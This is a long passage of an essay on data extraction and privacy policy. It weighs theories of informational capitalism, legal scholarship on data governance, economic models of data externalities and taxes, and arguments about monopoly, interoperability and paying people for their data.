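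The French economist Cédric Durand makes a more careful case in *Scouting capital's frontiers* (2022), where he admits that the resemblance to medieval Europe is distant and incomplete. He starts from the fact that a platform improves as more people use it. Its owner therefore offers free or cheap access, gathers more data from new users, and improves the service again, until a smaller rival has almost no chance of catching up. By then people need the platform to deal with one another, and its income resembles a road toll more than the price of a product. Durand concedes that such tolls can disappear. MySpace was the most visited website in America in 2006, before Facebook overtook it.

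Morozov replies that technology companies, unlike landlords, invest heavily. Alphabet's spending on research and development rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion on it in 2020 and employed one in every 153 American workers. Google uses engineers and data centres to produce search results, much as a carmaker uses machines to produce cars. He argues that capitalists have always taken resources as well as produced goods, and have used whatever was cheapest, including colonised land and unfree labour. If so, capitalism has always involved the kind of taking now seen with data, and calling it feudal makes ordinary capitalism look better than it is.

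The debate continued in 2025, with AI as new evidence. In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, Durand (2025) reports Morozov's point that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year and were fighting price wars over AI services. Durand replied that feudal lords also spent heavily to outdo each other, on castles and wars. He argued that if digital companies were productive in the usual capitalist way, the rest of the economy should be thriving. Instead, private investment net of depreciation collapsed in the euro area, Britain and the United States after 2008 and has not recovered, and productivity growth has been slowing since the mid-1990s.

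Durand's figures are inconclusive because the slowdown began before Google existed, and he acknowledges that inequality, finance and government policy also affect investment. Morozov is more convincing on whether these companies produce anything. But Durand is right that people find it hard to leave a service that their friends, customers or suppliers all use, and this gives its owner a power that Alder and Birch lack.

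The choice of name has practical consequences. If people surrender their data mainly because they can't leave a platform, making it easier to leave and increasing competition should improve privacy. If companies take data mainly because they fear their rivals, more competition could make things worse, as it does for Alder and Birch. Both pressures may act on the same company. Meta's users might find it hard to leave Instagram while Meta competes with OpenAI and Google to build the best model.

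### One cause, many outcomes

Capitalism alone can't explain why practices differ among capitalist companies and countries. Spotify pays for music, while Google takes pages without paying. OpenAI treats businesses and individuals differently. Durand contrasts the United States, where the Trump administration has been removing obstacles to the big technology companies, with China, where the Communist Party regulates them heavily and remains in control. He insists that the technology doesn't determine the outcome, but the profit motive doesn't either, since private technology companies compete in China too.

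Morozov's theory suggests a reply, which is that companies everywhere look for the cheapest resources, and what a resource costs depends on whether its owners can resist. Record labels own copyrights and can take Spotify to court. Business customers can cancel large contracts. The hiker can do neither, and so gets the worst terms. This is plausible, and if it is right, companies will pay for data when its owners are strong enough to make them and take it without paying when they aren't. But anyone who makes this reply also concedes a good deal to reformers, because if law and bargaining power decide who gets paid, changing them can change the practice even though companies want profit as much as before.

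The theory is also hard to prove wrong. Its supporters can say that a company collects data for profit and, if the company stops, that it must have found something more profitable. When Uber lost billions, Morozov said that it was seeking profit in the long run, which was a sensible explanation but one that would fit almost any loss. He also approves of the historian Fernand Braudel's description of capitalism as "infinitely adaptable". If capitalism can adapt to anything, it is compatible with every possible fact about data, and Morozov's theory risks the same circularity he found in Zuboff's.

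Arena's *Blame Profit, Absolve Technology?* questions whether profit explains even the companies' own choices. It argues that very high share prices free the big technology companies from the need to make money, and that some of their leaders want to colonise space or build a godlike intelligence. This somewhat weakens the claim that competition leaves managers no choice. But share prices are high largely because investors expect profits later, and a company that disappointed them for long enough would lose that freedom. Ambition and profit also both encourage data collection, since anyone trying to build a godlike intelligence will want as much data as possible.

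The argument has to rule something out to be testable. One version is that no limit on a valuable kind of data can last where companies still compete for profit. Spotify's licences are evidence against this, because a private company has paid heavily for its main material since it began. A critic of capitalism can answer that the record labels are capitalists too, and that the law protected their property from another business. A similar rule for hikers would have to survive without a rich industry to defend it.

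## The view that law gives companies their power over data

Record labels can make Spotify pay because copyright law gives them something to sell. In *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, a 2020 review of Zuboff's book and Julie Cohen's *Between Truth and Power* (2019), Yale law professor Kapczynski argues that law matters just as much when companies pay nothing. In response to Zuboff's complaint about an absence of law, she points out that Google relies on legal rules all the time and that many of them could be different. She builds on the work of Cohen, a legal scholar who calls the present system informational capitalism, an economy in which firms profit by gathering and controlling information.

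### Why data is free to take

American copyright law doesn't protect facts, so neither the hiker nor Google owns the fact that the hiker searched for boots three nights in a row. But letting whoever collects something first use it is still a legal rule, and courts and officials could have chosen a different one.

Kapczynski finds an early choice of this kind in a case about human cells. Doctors at the UCLA Medical Center removed cells from John Moore, a leukaemia patient, in an operation he had agreed to. Without his knowledge, they then developed and patented a cell line for making proteins potentially worth billions of dollars. In 1990 the California Supreme Court rejected Moore's claim that the cells were his property, because it feared that such claims would destroy the incentive to do medical research. A dissenting judge pointed out that the court could have adjusted the damages to reflect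 what each side had contributed, but Moore got no share of what the researchers had made from his body. AI developers who want to train on the hiker's photographs can make the same argument about innovation.

Other legal decisions made more data available to companies. In 1970 New York's highest court held that gathering public information about a person does not in itself invade their privacy. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, let companies collect data if they gave notice and users accepted a contract. Federal health privacy law lets hospitals exchange patients' records freely once they have removed the identifying details. Two former Google employees founded Flatiron Health in 2012 to pool such records for research, and the drug company Roche bought it in 2018 for $1.9 billion.

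### How companies keep others out

Once a company has the data, other rules help it to control who else can use it:

- Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable because rivals don't have it. In 1939 an influential summary of American law limited the term to things in continuous use in a business, such as a formula or a customer list. Later definitions cover almost any valuable commercial secret.
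- Contracts bind everyone who clicks "accept", and the hiker cannot change a word of them. Some platforms' terms also forbid research that might reveal how the platform works.
- Computer access law made breaking some of those terms a crime, on Kapczynski's account. The US Supreme Court narrowed the main statute in 2021, so this protection is weaker than when she wrote.
- Liability shields protect platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and platforms also face few consequences when they fail to keep data secure. They can therefore gather enormous amounts of material at little legal risk.

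Cohen argues that together these rules work almost like ownership. No statute gives Google ownership of its search logs, but Google can use them, keep them secret and charge for access to the predictions it makes from them.

A reformer would have to decide which of these rules to change, because some changes would hurt the hiker. If Congress forced Google to share its logs with rivals, Google would lose power, but more companies would have the hiker's search history. Contract law can also work against AI companies as well as for them. A developer that scrapes a website without asking benefits from the idea that public data is free to take, but the website's owner may use contract terms to try to stop it.

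### Beyond the reach of an ordinary vote

If legislatures and courts made these rules, a new majority might be able to undo them, but Kapczynski warns that companies are using other parts of the law to prevent that. She calls this "encasement", the protection of markets from democratic change.

In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property under the Constitution, so a government that publishes one after promising secrecy may owe compensation. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report their ingredients to the state, which could publish them if it found that this might benefit public health. Kapczynski expects Google, Facebook and others to use the same argument against any law that makes them reveal their data or algorithms.

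Companies also claim a right to free speech. In a 2003 case, a website accused Google of maliciously pushing it down the search rankings, and the court ruled that the rankings were Google's constitutionally protected opinions. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records showing what individual doctors prescribed. Kapczynski thinks the Constitution should protect speech that helps people govern themselves, and that the program controlling a car's brakes plainly doesn't. If courts treated all code as speech, she writes, Volkswagen could object to an order to fix the software it had designed to cheat emissions tests.

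Trade agreements are another obstacle. The agreement that replaced NAFTA bars the United States, Mexico and Canada from requiring companies to store data locally as a condition of doing business. It also limits their power to restrict transfers of data abroad, with an exception for legitimate public policy.

These obstacles are serious, but they vary by country and by the type of law. European legislatures are not bound by the American Constitution. In the United States, a law that limits what companies may collect is probably easier to defend against a trade-secret claim than a law that makes them publish what they already have.

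### What Zuboff leaves out

Kapczynski shares Zuboff's worry about autonomy but, like Doctorow, doubts that companies can control minds. In the best-known study of psychologically targeted ads, companies had to target about 7,700 people to gain one extra purchase. She also thinks that Zuboff's focus on the individual hides other kinds of private power. Amazon can watch the merchants on its marketplace and then compete with them. Automated programs cut disabled people off from support, and flawed algorithms affect whether people accused of crimes get bail, even if the people harmed have never used Instagram.

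Kapczynski is particularly bothered by a story in Zuboff's book about a man who came to repossess an elderly couple's car, learned that they were choosing between medicine and car payments, and paid their debt himself. Zuboff tells it to show the humanity that automated repossession lacks. Kapczynski asks why anyone should accept an economy in which the couple had to depend on his kindness. She concludes that the question is one of "data and democracy, not just data and dignity". Her criticism is fair, but it makes the problem much larger. A law that helped Amazon's merchants might do nothing for the hiker's privacy, and Kapczynski accepts Cohen's suggestion that no single law will be enough.

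### Adam, Ben and a tattoo

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, explains more precisely what privacy law overlooks. She distinguishes two kinds of relation. A vertical relation connects a person with the company that collects their data. A horizontal relation connects that person with other people whom the company or its customers can use the data to judge.

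Viljoen bases her main example on a real project. In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had given 19 companies and academic groups access to pictures of prisoners' tattoos, to help develop software to recognise gang symbols. She imagines a company, TattooView AI, that sells such software to the police. Adam is a prisoner whose tattoo is in the database. Ben has the same tattoo, and the police detain him because the software links it to a gang. In this version, a right to refuse might protect both men, since Adam would probably use it.

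In Viljoen's next version of the example, Adam is a former gang member who regrets his past. He posts a photo of his tattoo on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang symbol, hoping to help identify other members. TattooView AI buys the website and trains on the photo. Adam has consented and even approves of the purpose, but the police still detain Ben, who was never asked for his consent.

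In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen gives the less dramatic example of someone who sends their DNA to a testing company and so reveals information about relatives who never agreed to the test. One person's consent can expose many other people. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people downloaded a Facebook app, and through them the political consultancy obtained the profiles of about 87 million people, more than 300 for each person who downloaded the app.

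### Why consent and payment both miss Ben

Some reformers want companies to pay for data. This would give Adam some money but wouldn't help Ben, and it might make his position worse because payment encourages more people to share. Viljoen adds that the pressure to sell would fall hardest on people who most need the income. Stronger privacy rights would help Adam if the police used his picture against him, but would not stop the police from using it against Ben. Even if Adam deleted the picture, TattooView AI could learn the same pattern from someone else with the tattoo.

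Inference creates a similar gap for people who guard their own data. Viljoen imagines a woman, Amy, who keeps her pregnancy private. A company could learn of it from Amy's fertility app, or estimate a 95% chance that she is pregnant because she resembles other women known to be pregnant. Blocking the company's access to the app would not prevent it from making that estimate.

Economists class such effects on other people as externalities, like pollution. Viljoen accepts this description but thinks it is incomplete, because companies want data largely for what it tells them about other people. Smoke is an unwanted by-product of a factory, but TattooView AI has a product to sell only because Adam's data helps it to recognise Ben.

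The risks are also unequal. Suppose Alice installs a video doorbell and shares alerts with neighbours and the police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, may both gain some security from the camera, but they also lose some privacy. Cara also faces a greater risk that an alert will lead to violence against her. Viljoen argues that the law should treat this inequality as a harm in itself, even if Alice consented to everything.

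This is a strong argument that individual consent is not enough, but it doesn't show that consent is useless. A real right to refuse would let the hiker stop Meta from using their chats to choose which ads they see. Refusal is also more powerful when many people do it together, as Viljoen's own account of a water shortage shows.

### Waterorg and Watercorp

Viljoen imagines an organisation that records every time someone in a household fills the kettle, waters the garden or brushes their teeth. The records reveal when people wake up, how often they wash and when they are away. Viljoen considers this system under two different owners.

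Watercorp, a company, might use the data to help households save water, but it might also raise prices at busy times, steer people towards a client's bottled drinks, or sell what it learns to insurers and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority of a drought-prone town, collects the same data to reduce consumption and to plan how to share water fairly during shortages. The driest and poorest districts, where more of the residents belong to minorities, face the greatest risk of losing their supply.

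Some residents object to Waterorg's monitoring, including one Viljoen calls Cate. A rule based on consent treats the two organisations alike, so Cate could refuse both. But her refusal would not protect her from Waterorg's policies, because it could estimate her water use from similar households nearby. If many people refused, the plan might fail, and the poorer districts would suffer most. Paying households has the same flaw, since a price does not indicate whether the purpose is fair.

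Viljoen therefore concludes that Waterorg may be entitled to make collection compulsory, while Watercorp may be acting wrongly even if every household has agreed. Her test is whether everyone affected has a real say in why the data exists and how the organisation uses it. Meeting it would require public decisions about purposes, strict limits on other uses, confidentiality, and constitutional protection against abuse. She suggests that census offices and public libraries, which already hold information under similar rules, could take on wider responsibilities. She would also keep some individual rights, such as a right not to be picked out from data meant to show general trends. A trust that represents only the people who supply data would not be enough, because Ben would still have no vote.

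Viljoen's comparison is a little too favourable to Waterorg, because the two organisations differ in their purposes as well as in who controls them, and the public one is given a generous purpose. A real water authority with a large deficit might sell data to insurers too. A legislature could also forbid Watercorp to do so and require it to share water fairly, without taking it into public ownership. The example shows that purpose and accountability matter more than individual consent, but it doesn't show how much ownership matters.

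### Hartzog's case for firm limits

Ari Waldman, whose review in the online law journal Jotwell praised a draft of Viljoen's article, counted 42 comprehensive privacy bills in 28 US states between 2018 and 2020. Most proposals of the period took the vertical approach, giving individuals rights over their own data, and left companies to monitor their own compliance.

In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, explains why he expects such laws to disappoint. The title refers to a party game in which players guess which of three statements is false. Hartzog's two truths are that the AI industry will take everything it can and that people will get used to it. The lie is that companies will do this for people's benefit. He accepts that people will get some benefits, but doesn't think that is why companies build the tools.

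To support the first statement, he cites a Consumer Reports study that found nearly 48,000 companies had sent Facebook data about a single user. He also describes how Google held back facial recognition because it considered the tool too dangerous, but Clearview AI and PimEyes went ahead. Google was in the same position as Alder in the earlier example.

The second statement explains why consent gets weaker over time. People protest at a new kind of collection, then grow resigned to it and click "accept". If the law requires only their agreement, it will permit more as their resistance fades. In Europe, for example, Facebook's facial recognition had been unavailable after an earlier ban, but Facebook brought it back under the EU's new privacy law by asking users to opt in.

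However, Hartzog goes too far when he says that data collection only increases. Meta later shut down Facebook's facial recognition and deleted more than a billion face prints, according to a newspaper report he cites. The shutdown may not be permanent, since a Meta spokesman would not rule out using the technology in future glasses.

Hartzog wants lawmakers to set substantive limits that apply whatever a user clicks. He groups them into duties on companies, design rules, protective defaults, and "data dead ends", where data can go no further. For the hiker, a protective default might mean that Meta could not use AI chats for advertising unless the hiker turned this on. Meta could get around that default with a cleverly designed opt-in button. A dead end might prevent this by forbidding the use altogether.

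### Can legislation undo what law has done?

Since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has restricted who may use Americans' credit reports and for what purposes, as Viljoen notes. Credit agencies remained private and profitable. Congress could in principle write similar rules for chat logs or location records, which counts against the view that only ending capitalism can limit the use of valuable data.

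A critic of capitalism would object that if companies can get the laws they need, law is only their means of exercising power they already have. Kapczynski supplies some of the evidence. A fairly small group of drug companies, film studios, publishers and similar firms got strong intellectual property rules into world trade law. Google lobbied for trade rules against restrictions on data flows and commissioned a paper arguing that its search results are protected speech.

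But some of these rules came from outside business. Kapczynski admits that she, Cohen and other supporters of a free internet helped to spread ideas that later suited the platforms. Campaigners defended an academic programmer against government restrictions on encryption by arguing that software was speech. Scholars opposed property rights in data because they wanted knowledge to be open. Google benefited from both arguments, though it invented neither. This history suggests that ideas, and not only money, can change the law, though campaigners win more easily when their ideas also suit a rich industry.

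Democratic control has its own problem, as Viljoen's first example shows. TattooView AI is a private company, but the police officers who detain Ben work for an elected government, and most voters may approve of what they do. Viljoen can reply that by democracy she means people relating to each other as equals, so a majority that uses data to dominate a minority fails her test. That is a good standard, but somebody has to enforce it against the majority.

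Limits on data can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Some American states stopped employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms, to give people with records a fairer chance. Research cited by Viljoen suggests that employers then became more likely to discriminate against young Black applicants. Employers who could no longer ask each applicant probably guessed who had a record from the group they belonged to, which is another example of the horizontal problem.

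In Waterorg's town, the council could use the records that show which districts will run dry to protect those districts, but a council elected by the wealthier districts could equally use them to decide whose supply to cut. Cutting supply this way would be wrong under Viljoen's theory, but the residents would probably need a court to stop it, and Kapczynski's history gives them reason to worry about whose interests the courts will protect.

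## The view that better markets and rules are enough

In Viljoen's example, the police detain Ben because of a photo that Adam posted, so Ben suffers from a deal he had no part in. Some economists would tax or limit that harm, much as governments do with pollution, and leave the companies in private hands. Others who want to keep the market economy blame monopoly, and some doubt that there is much wrong with trading data for free services.

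### A sale that harms someone else

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a market in which one person's data reveals something about other people. Economists call this effect a data externality.

Suppose Ann and a different Ben use the same platform. They have similar habits, so Ann's data reveals 80% of what Ben's own data would. Full data about either of them is worth 6 to the platform. Ann values her privacy at 1 and Ben values his at 15.

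The platform offers Ann 1 for her data, and she accepts. It gets all the information it wants about Ann, which is worth 6, and 80% of what it wants about Ben, which is worth 4.8. Ben loses 80% of his privacy, a loss of 12, and nobody pays him.

| | Gains | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Platform** | 6 + 4.8 = 10.8 | 1 paid to Ann | +9.8 |
| **Ann** | 1 from the platform | 1 in privacy | 0 |
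| **Ben** | 0 | 12 in privacy | −12 |
| **Everyone** | | | −2.2 |

Ann agreed to the sale at a price she thought fair, but the three of them together are worse off by 2.2. The government could prevent this by charging the platform 12, the amount of Ben's loss. The platform makes only 9.8 from the deal, so it would not buy.

A charge like this is more flexible than a ban. If Ben valued his privacy at 10 instead of 15, he would lose 8, so the charge would be 8. The platform would pay it and still make a profit, and the sale would leave society better off by 1.8. But Ben would be worse off unless the government gave him the proceeds.

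Acemoglu and colleagues write society's total gain as the sum, over everyone, of (1 − *v*) × *L*. *L* is how much the platform learns about a person, measured by the improvement in its guesses, and *v* is the value the person places on privacy divided by what the platform would pay for the same information. Ann's *v* is 1/6 and Ben's is 2.5, so the sum is 5 − 7.2, which again gives −2.2. They prove that the market works perfectly if the data of people with a *v* above 1 overlaps with nobody else's. If it overlaps with the data of people like Ann, the market fails whenever the people with a *v* above 1 value their privacy highly enough.

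### Why data is so cheap

Overlap between people's data also lowers the price a platform pays for it. Suppose Carol and Dan each value their privacy at 10, and each person's data reveals 80% of the other's. If only Carol sells, the platform must pay her 10. But if Carol expects Dan to sell, she has only 20% of her privacy left to protect and will accept 2. Dan reasons the same way, so the two lose privacy they value at 20, and the platform pays them 4 in total, less than the 10 it would have paid for Carol's data alone.

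Each person accepts the offer of 2 only because they expect the other to accept. If each expected the other to refuse, both would still have their full privacy to protect and would turn the offer down. This is one argument for letting people bargain over their data together.

People can value their privacy highly and still sell their data for little. In the example of Carol and Dan, Carol sells for 2 although she values her privacy at 10. Economists have often taken people's willingness to give up data for little or nothing as evidence that they place little value on privacy, but that inference can be wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues' model shows that a data market can do more harm than good, but not whether today's market does, because they did not measure how much real people value their privacy.

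In one of their calculations, ten people value their privacy slightly less than the platform values their data, and ten others value theirs more. Even a weak correlation between the two groups' data can make the market harmful overall, so closing it would be an improvement. The exception is when the second group values privacy only very slightly more than the platform values the data.

### Taxes and a trusted go-between

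In theory, the right taxes would fix the market completely. But the rate would have to differ from person to person, and the tax office would need to know how much everyone values their privacy and how much their data overlaps. Acemoglu and colleagues call this impractical. A single rate would be simpler, but it could stop sales that do more good than harm.

They suggest that everyone instead give their data to a trusted mediator, which would remove whatever the sellers' data reveals about people who don't want to sell and pass on the rest. The platform would learn about Ann but not about Ben. Society would gain 5, whereas under the charge of 12 it gains nothing because no sale takes place. In the model, this arrangement never does worse than leaving the market unregulated or closing it.

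The mediator would have to hold Ben's data to know what to remove from Ann's, so Ben would have to trust it completely. The scheme also suits AI training badly, because a developer trains on one hiker's conversations to answer other hikers, many of whom never agreed to anything. If the mediator removed everything the conversations reveal about those people, there might be little left to learn from.

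Structural critics accept most of this reasoning but, like Viljoen, they don't see the harm to Ben as a mere side effect. Almost half of the platform's 10.8 gain comes from what it learns about him. A Marxist would add that the platform could profitably spend up to 9.8 fighting the charge, while Ben may not know he has lost anything.

### A surcharge on what data reveals

A tax equal to the harm an activity does to others is known as a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Intersectional Data and the Social Cost of Digital Extraction*, proposed one in January for data that reveals people's race, gender, disability and similar traits, especially in combination. Under the proposal, the price of a piece of data would be:

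V(X) = c_p + λ I(X;S)

X is the piece of data, such as the time someone opens a fitness app, and S is that person's full set of protected traits. c_p is the company's cost of producing or processing the data. I(X;S) is the mutual information between X and S, the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. λ is the charge per unit of that information.

Suppose half of a fitness app's users are disabled. Before the company knows anything about a user, its uncertainty about whether that user is disabled is one bit, as with a coin toss. If it can then guess correctly nine times out of ten from when people open the app, its uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so it has learned about 0.53 bits. If the surcharge rate, λ, is 10 cents a bit, the company owes about 5 cents. If it pays only for what each new piece of data adds, it can never owe more than 10 cents per user for this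 trait, however much it collects. Legislators would therefore have to set λ quite high to change what a profitable company does. Garrido-Merchán says that the choice of λ is political and that no calculation can settle it.

The formula measures what Ann's data reveals about Ann, so the company would not be charged for the harm to Ben unless the regulator also counted his traits. The charge also doesn't depend on how the company uses the information, so a hospital that wants to make its building accessible would pay the same as an insurer that wants to avoid disabled customers. Garrido-Merchán suggests that later versions could charge different rates for different uses.

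Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that pricing has limits. Some firms would find it profitable to pay the surcharge and carry on, and dominant ones could pass the cost on to customers. Regulators would need the right to audit companies, which would otherwise dispute or manipulate the measurements. The surcharge would also leave ownership unchanged and, in the paper's words, "does not abolish informational capitalism". But it would quantify the harm, and legislators could raise the charge if it proved too low, or ban the practice if the harm continued.

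This argument combines an explanation that owes a lot to Zuboff and Marx with a standard economic remedy, the surcharge. Structural critics can welcome the surcharge as a way to make extraction less profitable, but they doubt that governments would keep it high enough to matter, given how much the companies would gain from lowering it.

### Doctorow's case against monopoly

Doctorow thinks the main problem is that a few companies have become too powerful for anyone to control. In *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), he argued that an industry of four or five large companies can easily agree on the laws it wants and has the money to get them. He has since become famous for the word "enshittification". As Larkin explains it, a platform attracts users with promises, such as respecting their privacy, then betrays them to its business customers, and finally betrays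 those customers too.

Doctorow (2026) argues in *Regulating, fast and slow* that companies behave this way because neither regulators nor competitors can stop them. Regulators can demand a company's records and impose enormous fines, but appeals can take years, while competitors can take away customers immediately but can't change the rules of the market. Each also needs the other, because big companies buy their rivals or drive them out when there are no regulators, and companies without rivals become rich enough to outlast regulators in court. He adds that competition gives more influence to employees who want to behave well, because they can warn their bosses that customers will leave.

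Doctorow's favourite remedy is interoperability, which means letting one company's product work with another's, especially without the original maker's permission. When Chamberlain blocked other companies' apps from controlling its garage doors, customers had to look at seven ads before they could open or close the garage. A programmer could write an app without the ads and sell it to every owner. However, as Doctorow (2026) explains in *Adversarial interoperability is a team sport*, that programmer would risk up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine under Section 1201 of America's 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act. American trade negotiators then pressed other countries to pass similar laws.

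The same law protects data collection. People can block ads and trackers on a website with a browser extension, but adding a blocker to a phone app may mean breaking a digital lock. Doctorow thinks this is why companies are keen to move people from websites to apps. He argues that if blockers were legal on every device, companies could raise money to build them and might earn billions by protecting people from Facebook.

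He overstates the law a little when he says it forbids reverse-engineering apps for any reason. It prohibits breaking digital locks, with some exceptions, though he considers its safeguards a sham. But his main point holds, because the criminal penalties apply to people who break locks for commercial gain, and they are the ones who could turn a hobbyist's trick into a product for everyone.

By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI coding assistants to replace the software on their smart televisions and get rid of ads and surveillance. Doctorow was delighted that AI had made this much easier, but he did not think it solved the problem. He compared jailbreaking a television to installing Linux, which once took him weeks and became easy after well-funded companies polished the operating system. A company can't openly do the same for television jailbreaks while it risks prosecution.

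AI may also create new monopolies. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) warns that a few companies could control the AI agents that book restaurants and compare health insurance for people. The article draws on a longer Open Markets Institute report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. These agents pose a privacy risk because an agent that chooses someone's insurance needs to know about their health. The more it knows, the harder it is to start again with another company's agent.

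### Would competition reduce data collection?

More competition among companies that make money from data could easily lead to more collection. Alder and Birch collect hikers' data because they compete. The nine workplace monitoring products also had rivals, yet all of them passed on workers' data. Employers choose the product in that market, so workers who want privacy can't reject a product by refusing to buy it.

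Acemoglu and colleagues added a second platform to their model and found that competition can leave society better or worse off. A rival may attract people like Ann by offering them a better deal for their data, which still exposes people like Ben. Users may also split between the two platforms and lose the benefit of being on the same one, leaving society worse off than under a monopoly. But if that benefit is large enough, the threat that users will all leave for the rival can restrain a platform, and competition then does better than monopoly.

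The philosopher Julian David Jonker raises a different objection in *Is Data Labor?*, arguing that users have little bargaining power because any platform can manage without any one of them, and that this would still be true if there were many platforms. Breaking up Meta would therefore not strengthen an individual user's threat to leave.

Doctorow's good reply is that he wants competition from companies that sell protection as well as from those that collect data. A firm that sells tracker blockers makes more money when it blocks more tracking. He also wants privacy laws, and thinks competition would make them easier to pass and enforce. As evidence of demand, he says that 96% of iPhone owners opted out of Facebook's surveillance. That shows how many people want privacy when it takes a tap on the screen, but not how many would pay for it.

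Blockers work best against behavioural tracking. They could stop an app from reporting the hiker's location, but the hiker can't ask ChatGPT to plan a holiday without telling it something about the holiday. OpenAI then decides what to do with the conversation. Software on the hiker's phone also can't stop a developer from copying a photo that is already public. To limit scraping and training on conversations, competition would have to be combined with rules about what companies may do with data once they have it. Antitrust action alone would probably spread data collection among more companies.

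Critics of capitalism agree that monopolies are powerful, but deny that smaller companies would want less data. Doctorow supports competition, but is closer to these critics than he might seem. In *Capital formation*, Doctorow (2026) says that even people who think greed will always drive companies to cheat have a reason to support competition, because governments can control small companies more easily. He also blames the stock market. According to Larkin, he notes that investors value growing technology companies at about twice as many years' earnings as mature ones, so managers must keep promising to take over another industry. An antitrust case would not remove the pressure on managers to make these promises.

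### The case that the exchange is mostly fair

The most optimistic view is that people get a good deal. Search engines, maps and social networks are free, and people value them highly. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked thousands of Americans to choose between keeping such services and giving them up for money. The median person wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, and $322 to go without social media. Most of these choices were hypothetical, but even a much smaller figure for search would be a lot for a free service.

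The figure for social media needs more caution, since people may use a network mainly because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that American college students wanted money to leave TikTok or Instagram if other students stayed, but that users would, on average, have paid for everyone, including themselves, to leave. So someone can demand payment to give up an app and still wish it didn't exist.

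It is also hard to defend data collection with either figure. The $17,530 is what people would lose if search disappeared, but a privacy law would leave them with a search engine that kept less data about them. The relevant figure is how much they would lose from any drop in its quality, which is probably far smaller. Google could still show a boot ad to someone who had just typed "walking boots" without keeping a history of where they had been.

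Targeted advertising can also help small firms. A workshop that makes walking boots for very wide feet might earn $30 on each pair before advertising. If one person in 500 is interested, one in ten of those buys, and each ad costs a cent to show, the workshop spends $50 on untargeted ads for every pair it sells and goes out of business. If targeting finds a group in which one person in 20 is interested, the workshop can pay four cents a view and still spend only $8 per sale, so it survives and people with wide feet get boots that fit.

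This benefit is real, but the workshop may not keep it. Other bootmakers will bid for the same customers, and as ad prices rise, Meta can take more of the remaining $22, which is the last stage of enshittification. The workshop might also do nearly as well by advertising on a website about foot problems, where it could find customers without anyone tracking them.

Defenders of the exchange also warn that strict rules help the largest companies. Meta can easily afford a legal team that costs $500,000 a year, but the expense could ruin a start-up. A ban on scraping might be even more unequal, because developers that had already scraped the web would keep their models while newcomers would have to pay for licences. Doctorow, arguing from the opposite side, similarly claims that only small companies obey Europe's privacy law, because the large American companies can spend 10 to 15 years fighting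 it in Irish courts.

These are strong arguments against badly designed rules. Legislators could exempt small firms from paperwork or make developers pay for material they have already used. Structural critics accept that free services are valuable and that some rules protect incumbents. But they deny that using a service shows that people have freely accepted its terms, especially when every alternative has similar terms.

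### Is using Instagram a kind of work?

In a 2024 article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, Jonker asks whether users get a fair exchange for their data, but doesn't calculate a fair price. Jonker considers whether the law should treat supplying data as labour, an idea that the writer Jaron Lanier and the scholars Eric Posner and Glen Weyl had helped popularise.

The obvious objection is that scrolling through Instagram doesn't feel like work. Jonker compares two people who are too busy playing the video game *Call of Duty* to come to dinner, an investment analyst relaxing after work and a professional player practising a manoeuvre. Only the professional can reasonably claim to be working. People ordinarily think of work as something that takes effort and deserves priority and pay, and most of the activity that produces data doesn't fit that description. A professor who looks something up for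 a research paper is working for the university, but few people would say the professor is also working for the search engine, even though it learns from the search.

Jonker thinks the better comparison is with the reasons for labour law. Most people need a wage, an employer can usually replace a worker more easily than the worker can replace the job, and no contract can spell out everything a boss may later ask for. Similarly, nearly everyone online gives up data, a platform loses little when one person leaves, and its terms let it use the data in new ways later. Labour law responds to workers' weak bargaining power with minimum standards and the right to organise, and Jonker thinks data law could do something similar.

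Weak bargaining power doesn't prove that the exchange is unfair, however. Shoppers can't haggle in a supermarket either, but they often get reasonable prices because they can compare shops. The hiker can't easily compare what Meta and OpenAI will do with a conversation in five years, but does know whether today's answer about trails was useful. Jonker's argument is therefore stronger for future uses of data than for the exchange as a whole.

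### Paying people for data

If people supply something valuable, companies could pay them for it. They could pay people individually or through a data dividend, a regular payment to the public from the money companies make with data. Both would be incremental reforms.

Individual payments would probably be small. The hiker's photographs make almost no difference to a model trained on billions of others, so Meta has little reason to offer much for them. The hiker, like Carol, has little reason to refuse a low offer. Jonker expects that if people owned their data as individuals, they would sell it or give it away and end up roughly where they are now.

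A dividend avoids this problem by paying everyone out of the total, but each person's share would be small. Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024 and had more than 3.3 billion daily users, so even if it had paid out the entire profit, each user would have received less than $19 for the year.

A deeper objection, which Morozov raised in the Guardian in 2019, is that paying people for data ties their income to the companies' growth. Suppose the hiker received $500 a year from a tax on AI companies' profits and relied on it to pay rent. A law against using conversations for advertising would protect the hiker's privacy but reduce the payment. Many voters in that position might oppose the law, and the companies would surely remind them that it would reduce their payments.

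This would be less serious if a government paid the same $500 out of general taxes, as a basic income, because the hiker would then lose little or nothing when Meta's profits fell. Jonker points out that a basic income would also avoid the need to decide whose data counts, but would give people no more power over a platform's terms.

Structural critics agree that the companies owe the public something for what they have taken. They deny that payment is enough, because the hiker would still have no say in what Meta collects, and the payment would give the hiker a reason to hope that it collects more.

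## Small reforms that open the way to larger change, and those that block it

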